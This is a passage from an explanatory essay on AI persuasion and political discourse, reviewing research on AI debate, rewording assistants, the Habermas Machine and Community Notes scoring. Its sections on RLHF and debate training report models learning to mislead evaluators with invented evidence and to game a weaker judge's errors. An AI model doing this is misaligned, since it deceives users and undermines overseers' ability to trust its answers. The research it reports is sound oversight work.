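The warnings themselves showed how true statements can mislead. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and donated to Democrats. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticized their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only factual statements and authentic photographs, yet each group became more likely to think that ChatGPT favored the other side.

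The campaigner's chatbot would be more vulnerable to this kind of attack than ChatGPT because it openly promotes one side. Her opponents could truthfully tell commuters who paid for it. More accurate claims wouldn't prevent this, but she could have the chatbot disclose at the start who runs it and what it is meant to achieve. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test whether people react better when the disclosure comes from the chatbot itself.

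## Debate between persuasive models before a judge

A chatbot that argues for a congestion charge with one commuter at a time has no opponent to contradict it, and in one-sided conversations like this, true claims are not consistently more persuasive than false ones. A second, equally capable model arguing against the charge could point out whatever the first one got wrong or left out. If this works, training models to win arguments would also leave listeners better informed, which is the strongest case for making AI persuasive.

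Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed such a contest as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It works like this:

1. Two models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true, useful information.
5. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each learns to say whatever makes it most likely to win.

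In their example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first model objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters pick out the point that decides the matter, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

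### Why winning might require honesty

The argument that this game rewards honesty depends on four premises:

- *It is harder to lie than to refute a lie.* Suppose a model gives a false count of the prime numbers below a billion. It must also say how many lie in the lower half of that range, so its count for at least one half is wrong. The opponent picks that half, the model has to split it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number.
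- *The judge can assess the point where the debate ends.* Someone who could never count all those primes can still check whether one number is prime.
- *Debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal.* Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the judge the coin.
- *Training finds the best strategies.* A model that hasn't learned to expose lies will lose to a dishonest one.

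If all four premises hold, a model that lies will be caught and lose, so a model's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treat the first premise as something to test in each setting.

They also give a mathematical version. Let H be a quick test that the judge can apply to a question q. A model without an opponent needs only one argument x that passes:

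> ∃x: H(q, x) = 1

With an opponent, x must still pass after every possible reply y:

> ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Each round adds an argument or reply. If the debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge who can run only quick tests could settle any question in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes finding the best move in a board game of limited length.

Real models may not be able to play perfectly, though. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the original argument lets the honest debater use an exponential number of computing steps, so a real model might be right but lack the computing power to prove it. They designed new versions of the game in which the honest debater can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many.

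### The hidden-passage experiment

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and three rounds of argument. A tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story, so debaters couldn't pass off invented quotations as real.

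The comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. The persuasion chatbots in earlier experiments were essentially consultants, because researchers told them which side to take and nobody argued back.

To make the models more persuasive, the team used best-of-N selection, the method that Hackenburg's team later used on political chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Nothing in this selection rewarded being right. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%:

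| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The team also ran a tournament of 20 debaters of varying skill. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because optimization improved arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the wrong one. In consultancy, optimization helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more, and the judge became less accurate. This is the best evidence that having an opponent changes the effect of persuasion training, but both trends come from AI judges. The human results show that people judge more accurately with debate than with consultancy, but not that more persuasive debaters make people more accurate.

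The quotation tool was probably essential. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story, and the judge would have had no way to tell.

### Where debate helps less

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. Most judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and a judge as capable as the debaters did worse with debate than alone.

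Debate may therefore help mainly by giving judges information they lack. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal similarly found that debate helped only when the model criticizing an answer was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Commuters usually know less about a traffic forecast than a well-briefed model does, so in this respect debate suits them.

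Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where a model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. Judges in consultancy were about as convinced when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. An opponent can therefore protect an audience from a communicator who is sincerely mistaken as well as from one who is lying.

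Replies may matter less than the theory suggests. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama model on debates against copies of itself, using an AI judge's confidence as the reward. The judge became 4 points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training consultants in the same way brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The team then compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

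| What the judge read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One side's case | 68% |
| Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Debate beat a one-sided case by 9 points, and seeing both cases together accounted for 7 of them. This is good news for public communication, where printing two statements side by side is much easier than staging an exchange.

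### Training for approval without an opponent

Developers commonly train language models on human approval, usually without an opponent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what this does to a model that answers questions about long passages. They trained it to score well on a reward model that imitated human evaluations, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them.

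People approved more of the trained model's answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted wrong answers 65.1% of the time, up from 41.0% before training. Training with a second reward model, built from general chatbot preferences, produced a similar rise, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, but it learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with coherent but false arguments. The evaluators could have caught these errors with more time, but a commuter is unlikely to spend even three minutes checking a campaign letter.

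In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that adding an opponent during training makes a model less prone to exploit its judge's errors. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdict as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to get wrong solutions past the judge, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic arguing that each solution was wrong, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that figure and the 72.6% peak.

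The critic also needed restraining. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but prevented some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in similar ways. Competition therefore favours truth only if the judge's weaknesses don't give one side an advantage.

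### Judges with strong prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have prior opinions, as few do about an obscure science-fiction story. The researchers recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, citing sources that the researchers supplied. Judges could question the models during three rounds, and the researchers checked the judges' verdicts against scientific articles. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

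In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known facts about science and technology instead of politically charged claims. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The team first asked participants about the general subject, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed, and then about a narrower claim. In the main comparison, 92 people each read one debate and 80 talked to a consultant.

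The table gives the percentage of correct judgments before and after:

| Study and prior belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman: mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Rahman: skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Carro: true general belief | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Carro: false general belief | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |

In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges. The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for skeptics, are debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy, and the lead among skeptics is within the margin of error. The lead is larger among mainstream judges mostly because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started out right, mainstream judges gave up the right answer in about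 60% of sessions and skeptics in 39%.

Both groups started at a little over 60% accuracy, so having mainstream views hardly helped people judge specific claims. The study therefore shows that debate can improve factual judgments on a contested subject, but it doesn't test whether debate can get people to switch sides. The 68 judges also took part in many sessions each, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 896 independent sessions.

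In Carro's experiment, debate raised overall accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% of judges moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4% moved the other way. People with a false general belief gained most, but they had more room to improve and were still wrong more often than right after the debate. Neither group's gain is statistically significant by itself. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

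The weaker final scores may be due to the lack of verified evidence. In one debate, a model correctly argued that the United States had restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, citing Concorde. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers Concorde would know this was wrong, but the judges were unfamiliar with the subject and weren't allowed to look anything up. The debaters also wrote only 100 words per turn, and the judges couldn't question them.

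### What a campaign message lacks

A campaign letter doesn't include the other side's reply. The other side can send its own letter, but the two campaigns may have very different budgets and tools. If only one campaign has a highly persuasive model, voters get something closer to consultancy than to debate.

Even when both campaigns are equally skilled, few voters compare their arguments directly. A commuter might read the campaigner's letter in March and a leaflet from the car-park owners in April. Arnesen's judge similarly considered each case separately in one arrangement and scored 72%, compared with 75% when it read both together. But the judge always received both cases, while the commuter may throw the leaflet away.

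"Will the average drive be 4 minutes shorter?" has a correct answer, although nobody can confirm it until the charge is in force. But there is no correct answer to "Are 4 minutes and better buses worth £1,300 a year?", because two people who agree on every fact can weigh time and money differently. These experiments all score judges against a known answer, so they can't show whether debate improves answers to the second question. Debate could still correct factual mistakes that affect how people answer it.

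The judges in these studies also had to find the right answer, while someone reading a campaign letter may only want reasons to keep their existing beliefs.

### Supplying the best opposing case

An assistant could supply part of what is missing by including in the campaigner's letter the strongest case against the charge it makes. Readers would then see both sides together, which accounted for most of debate's benefit in Arnesen's experiment.

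A model rewarded for winning support for the charge shouldn't write this opposing case, because a weak one would earn it more reward. A separate copy of the model, rewarded for persuading readers to reject the charge, would have the same skill and the opposite incentive. Both copies should have the city's forecast, a tool that verifies quotations from it, and the same word limit. The limit is needed because the critic in the mathematics experiment won easily by writing more.

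The opposing model would be particularly useful against paltering, which fact-checkers tend to miss. If the campaigner promised "up to 15 minutes" in the letter and left out the cost, the opposing model would gain by pointing out the 4-minute average and the £1,300 a year. The developer wouldn't have to define in advance what counts as a misleading impression.

The campaigner has a reason to refuse, since a good argument against the charge will probably lose her some support. Readers may not gain much either. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which debates between AI personas shifted people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, though the debates gave some protection to people especially prone to confirmation bias.

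She might more readily accept a private version, in which the opposing model attacks her draft before she sends it and she decides what to change. Readers still wouldn't see both sides, and she could ignore a damaging objection if she thought nobody else would raise it. But she would have a selfish reason to correct "up to 15 minutes", since the car-park owners could easily find the same weakness and embarrass her.

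Neither version would necessarily make the camps less hostile, because rewarding models for winning doesn't penalize insults. If readers respond well to sneering at car-park owners, both models may learn to sneer.

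## Assistants that suggest more respectful wording

An assistant that only rewords a person's message does a narrower task than a model trained to win arguments. The person supplies the position and the reasons, and the assistant suggests wording that an opponent would find less hostile. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues tested such an assistant on American gun policy in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

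### The gun-policy experiment

The team recruited 1,574 people and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who didn't. Each pair discussed the subject in a text chat. In some pairs, chosen at random, OpenAI's model GPT-3 offered rewordings to one of the two partners. A message went through these steps:

1. The user writes a message. Suppose her partner has just argued that background checks only burden law-abiding owners, and she types, "That's ridiculous. Checks keep guns away from violent people."
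2. The system holds the message back. It does this with her first message of more than four words and then on every other turn, whatever her tone.
3. GPT-3 proposes three rewordings that fit the conversation, in random order.
4. She sends one of them, edits one, or sends her original.
5. Her partner receives the version she chose, and the conversation continues.

Each rewording uses a different technique. For this message, GPT-3 might have offered:

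| Technique | Rewording |
|---|---|
| Restating the partner's point | "You're saying checks mostly burden people who already follow the law. I think they also keep guns away from violent people." |
| Validating the partner's right to hold it | "I can see why checks would frustrate a responsible owner. I still think they keep guns away from violent people." |
| Politeness | "I see this differently. I think checks help keep guns away from violent people." |

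Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions (1,798 of 2,742), but both totals are probably twice too high. The group sizes imply that users saw suggestions only about 1,300 times, and the team's analysis of tone covers 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798. If the team counted each occasion twice, once for each partner, the acceptance rate is still correct.

After the chat, participants rated the quality of the conversation, including whether they felt heard and understood. They also answered questions about *democratic reciprocity*, the willingness to give political opponents the same hearing you want for yourself. One item was "I respect the opinions of people who disagree with me on gun regulation."

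The assistant mainly helped the user's conversation partner. When the user had seen at least one set of suggestions, the partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In full-length conversations, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Users themselves didn't rate the conversation higher, which makes sense because nobody was rewording the messages they received, but their reciprocity rose nearly as much as their partners'.

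Neither partner's views on gun policy changed more than in unassisted chats, so the assistant did not affect issue polarization. It is less clear whether the assistant reduced affective polarization, because people can respect their opponents' opinions without feeling warmly toward them. Argyle and colleagues call reciprocity a possible precursor to lower animosity. They found no lasting effects nearly three months later.

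Many people also left early. Conversations were supposed to continue until the user had seen four sets of suggestions, but only 698 participants (44%) had one that lasted that long. The team compared people whose conversations had reached the same length with and without the assistant, which is fair only if the assistant didn't affect who stayed. Reassuringly, 232 or 233 people from each of the three groups (users, partners and unassisted participants) reached the end. The increase from 2.5 to 6 points is weaker evidence that more suggestions do more good, because nobody assigned people to long conversations, and those who stayed may have been the ones who respond best to courtesy.

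### Why the target was feeling understood

Argyle and colleagues chose feeling understood as their goal, rather than agreement, partly because earlier research had linked it to better relations between people and groups, and partly because conversations across political divides can have benefits even when nobody changes their mind. They also wanted a tool that pushes no political agenda. An assistant can serve both sides of the gun debate equally if it aims at understanding, but aiming at agreement requires deciding who should change their mind.

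That aim also suits the congestion-charge campaigner, provided that the rewording still says what she meant.

### When a polite rewrite changes sides

Argyle's team checked that the rewordings stayed on topic, but a rewording can stay on topic and still argue the opposite of the original. In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 disagreeing Reddit replies using six strategies: hedging, acknowledging the other person's feelings, asking for or repeating details, finding common ground, expressing gratitude, and stating any agreement.

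Raters then compared rewrites of 75 replies with the originals on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores meant the rewrite seemed more open to the other side. The six strategies averaged between 1.54 and 1.71. They did better than a plain paraphrase or a bare instruction to be "more receptive", and they helped most when the original was toxic.

Some of these rewrites reversed the author's view. In one exchange, a commenter wrote that Democrats and Republicans both love their country, and the author insisted in reply that Democrats hate America. All six rewrites dropped that claim and either argued against it or accepted the commenter's view. In another exchange, the author told a white commenter that their whole family was automatically privileged. One rewrite attributed this opinion to the commenter and then disagreed with it.

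An automatic check for contradictions flagged between 1.3% and 2.8% of the rewrites, depending on the strategy. The rate was 1.0% for paraphrases and 5.0% for the bare instruction. If a campaign published 1,000 rewritten replies without reading them, 13 to 28 might contradict their authors. The check also doesn't cover anything the model adds, and Kambhatla and colleagues call their automatic measures imperfect.

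The ratings make the problem worse. Raters judged, for example, which reply would be more likely to make them angry, and a reply that gives in will do well on that measure. The "agreement" strategy scored highest. In early trials it had tended to make GPT-4 simply agree with the other person, so the team changed the instruction to "compromise and agreement". A developer who used such ratings as a reward could easily train an assistant to concede.

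Suppose a commuter complains that £6 a day is robbery, and the campaigner types, "Nonsense. Cars are choking this city, and £6 is the least you people should pay." An assistant might offer her three rewrites:

| Rewrite | Still supports £6? | Still blames cars? | Insults the reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know £6 a day is a lot. I still support it, because cars are choking this city." | Yes | Yes | No |
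| "Perhaps a charge of around £6 could be worth considering, as traffic is a problem." | Barely | No | No |
| "I agree that £6 a day is too much. We need a fairer way to cut traffic." | No | No | No |

All three rewrites would pass a test based on a hostility score. To find the faithful one, the assistant has to list the claims in the original and check whether each rewrite keeps them at about the same strength. Even the first rewrite loses her anger, and some critics object that demands for civility favour the powerful.

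### Do writers catch the changes?

Argyle's users approved every message before it went out, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* that such approval is a weak safeguard. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The team asked the writers to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed it only 23% of the time, usually slightly, and preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

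About 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated both versions. On 100-point scales, AI made writers seem 4.5 points friendlier and 3.7 points less angry, but also 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Nobody had told the models to be polite or to argue harder. A friendlier tone therefore doesn't show that an assistant has left a writer's position unchanged. Readers who see many such texts might conclude that the other side's views are further from their own than they really are.

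Rewording caused less distortion than drafting. Across 20 scales, readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points when the model worked from only a rating, and by 4.8 to 6.0 points when it worked from the writer's full paragraph.

Most writers said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme. But warning them that it tends to didn't change how often they edited the text or how often they preferred it. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't reliably help either. The apparent increase in extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference within the margin of error.

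Selecting among several drafts worked better. The team trained one reward model to predict how extreme readers would find an AI draft, and another to predict, from the writer's bullet points, how extreme they would find the writer's own paragraph. The system then sent the draft with the smallest gap between the two predictions:

> choose the draft y that minimizes | s(y) − t(b) |

Here s(y) is the predicted stance of the draft, and t(b) is the predicted stance of the paragraph the writer would have produced from bullet points b. If readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70 and three drafts at 86, 79 and 72, the system picks the third. This method is best-of-N selection with fidelity as the score instead of persuasion. It cut the increase in extremity by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4.

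Writers preferred the less extreme AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9% before the correction. Readers tend to see extreme writers as clearer and more confident, so the less extreme drafts also lost some of the qualities writers wanted. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences would probably undo the correction.

Greater fidelity may also reduce persuasion. In a further study of 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points more than the writers' own. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI version had changed readers' impressions a lot, and undetectable where it had changed them little. But these impressions included clarity and informativeness as well as stance, so some of the advantage may come from better writing, which an assistant could keep while staying faithful to the writer.

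### Rewriting news for the other side

Newsrooms have a different problem. Readers may reject a story as soon as they recognize its politics. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) took ten opinion headlines, each with a one-line summary, from the liberal American outlet MSNBC and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite them. Readers then rated a mix of originals and rewrites.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" became "Trump's new criticism of the Civil Rights Act is a permission to discriminate". In the second, it could rephrase whole sentences in a style meant to suit conservatives, and it described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination".

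Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini play the readers, giving each simulated reader the characteristics of a real one. The table shows how much the rewrites changed conservatives' ratings. The bias scale runs from 0 to 6 and the others from 1 to 7:

| | Word swaps, real readers | Word swaps, simulated readers | Reframing, real readers | Reframing, simulated readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
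| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Openness to the perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Word swaps had no effect distinguishable from zero on the 176 real readers. Reframing improved all four ratings among another 176 conservatives, though each by less than half a point. The 172 liberals in the same experiment weren't put off by the reframed headlines and found them slightly more trustworthy.

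The simulated readers responded to word swaps that did not affect real readers, and five other OpenAI models made the same mistake. For reframing, o3-mini correctly predicted the direction of the effect but overestimated its size among conservatives, especially for bias and completeness. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly. The models predicted that people with strong political identities would respond most, but the real readers who responded most were those with little trust in the media. Training a respectful assistant on a simulated audience, as El and Zou trained their message writers, could therefore produce one that swaps words without affecting real readers.

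The reframing that worked also changed the content more than the word swaps did. Conservative raters who compared the versions side by side saw an added, missing or altered factual claim in 38.1% of judgments, compared with 24.0% for the word swaps. In the civil rights headline, the reframing turned the columnist's own accusation into a view held by unnamed people. Some of the extra openness may come from weakening the accusation rather than wording it more fairly. Even the word swap made that headline inaccurate, because the article was about an executive order, which does more than criticize a law.

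### Politer comments that take sides more

If assistants make people sound friendlier and more extreme, online debate might become both more civil and more divided. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for this effect in 6.9 million posts and comments on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. To measure political slant, they counted phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favour, such as "gun violence" and "illegal immigrants".

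After the release, liberal-leaning users' comments moved 0.003 to the left and conservative-leaning users' comments moved 0.003 to the right, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team equates this with moving a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. A shift this small can do that because most comments are very close to the middle. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or roughly 1%.

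One-sidedness increased mostly among users who seldom commented. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, which suggests that they were using AI. Hostility and toxicity fell more clearly among frequent commenters, whose writing showed much less sign of AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms, but something unrelated to AI could also have made frequent commenters more civil.

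They attribute the rise in one-sidedness to flattery. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved toward the position of the post they answered. This moderated replies to opponents but reinforced agreement among allies, and the second effect was stronger.

That explanation depends on identifying AI-assisted comments, which the study does poorly. Its detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, although most were posted before ChatGPT existed. The team labelled the lowest-scoring 30% as AI-assisted, so the label must include many comments that people wrote alone. The before-and-after comparison doesn't rely on the detector, but it can't prove that ChatGPT caused the shift, and it covers what people posted rather than what they believed. Röttger's experiments are better evidence that AI assistance itself makes political writing both friendlier and more extreme.

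### What the assistant does to the writer

A suggestion can also change the mind of the person who accepts it. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others got suggestions for continuing their text from an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

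People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction, leaving the two groups about 0.4 apart.

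Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned toward the assistant's side in their posts. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they find themselves writing.

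The size of the shift is plausible, since it is close to what Velez's team found in their social media pilot. But the survey came right after the writing task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted. The assistant was also strongly biased, and many people have no firm view on the topic.

Argyle's users, by contrast, accepted most of the suggestions they saw and didn't change their views on guns. Opinions about guns may be harder to shift, but the suggestions also differed. GPT-3 was supposed to keep each user's position and change only the tone, while Jakesch's assistant supplied arguments for one side. If that difference explains the results, keeping the writer's position protects writers as well as readers. A rewrite that concedes the other side's point without telling the writer misrepresents her, and it may also start to persuade her.

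This matters if the campaigner puts a writing assistant on her website to help residents send the council their views on the charge. If the assistant suggests arguments for the charge, some residents will write letters that favour it more than they do, and some may then come to favour it more themselves. An assistant that only rewords residents' drafts should have neither effect, as long as someone checks the rewrites against the drafts. The councillors couldn't tell from the letters which kind she had chosen.

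## Rewarding text that opposing groups both accept

An assistant that tries only to please an opponent can succeed by giving in, as some of the rewrites in Kambhatla's study did. A developer can prevent this by also asking the writer's own side and rewarding only text that both sides accept. Researchers call this *bridging*. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, applied a version of it to small groups who disagreed about policy. Community Notes applies it to corrections of misleading posts on the social network X.

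### The Habermas Machine

In 2023, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had 5,734 British adults work with an AI mediator. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. A discussion took about 15 minutes:

1. Up to five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
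2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model, the *personalized reward model*, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this to produce a few statements for the group to read.
5. The members rank those statements themselves and privately criticize the one that comes first.
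6. The model writes new statements that take the critiques into account, and the members rank again.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement that wins every comparison wins the election, and near-identical statements don't split the vote. Every member's ranking counts equally, so three members who agree can still outvote the other two.

To compare the machine with people, the team formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words to 105), but members still agreed with them more after the team adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, though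 no better at including the minority's view.

The critiques also helped. Between 64% and 68% of members preferred the revised statement to the first one. People may like a revision simply because they worked on it, so the team gave 245 other people revisions written either with or without their critiques. This group ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

Both models were versions of Chinchilla, which was already old when the paper appeared, but the trained machine seemed to do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given a prompt. Training on what real groups had endorsed apparently helped more than using a stronger model.

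### Whose views moved

The team measured agreement in each group by subtracting the minority's share from the majority's. A group split four to one scores 60, and a group split three to two scores 20. After the discussions, the score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

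In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement, and their views did not converge. Exposure to other views alone therefore doesn't explain the convergence in the mediated groups. The mediator may not have to be an AI, because groups converged about as much when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and people took several minutes.

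These results concern issue polarization and don't show whether members liked each other more.

The statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. The team estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's opinions, from 0 if it reflected only the majority to 1 if it reflected only the minority. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques.

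But people tended to move toward the majority view. Support for it grew in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while support for the minority view grew in 20% to 26%. If one supporter of the congestion charge joins four commuters who oppose it, the statement will probably treat her view fairly, but she is still more likely to move toward their view than they are to move toward hers.

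The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The team found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts. However, the assembly left out the expert testimony that such events normally include, and the machine doesn't check facts, so if everyone in a group has the same wrong idea about what prisons cost, the statement may repeat it.

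### Is a shared statement worth having?

*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Group members using the Habermas Machine write to a computer and never talk to each other. Tessler's team had conceded part of this objection in the original paper, which notes that private mediation gives up body language and the chance to build relationships.

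A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe several views, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". That is a good answer for a citizens' assembly, but it doesn't help an advocate much, because her letter is supposed to take a side.

Few similar experiments have followed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* says that despite the speculation and demonstrations, researchers have done relatively little to test whether language models help people deliberate. Michiel Bakker, one of the paper's two lead authors, went on to work on Community Notes, where a bridging score already decided which notes users saw.

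### How Community Notes scores a note

X, then called Twitter, launched the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers propose short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, which a large enough one-sided crowd could arrange. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced that rule with a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

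> predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, i_u is rater u's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The product f_u f_n is positive when the note leans the rater's way and negative when it leans the other way. The bridging score is i_n, the note's helpfulness after leniency and viewpoint have explained as much as they can.

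The algorithm estimates every term from the ratings alone, without labels for which raters are on the left or the right. On X, the main division it finds corresponds closely to left and right. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic rule for publishing a note as i_n above 0.4 and f_n between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose someone posts that the congestion charge will cost drivers £5,000 a year, and two volunteers propose notes:

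- Note A: "Another lie from the car lobby. It's £1,300."
- Note B: "At £6 a day, someone who drives in every working day would pay about £1,300 a year."

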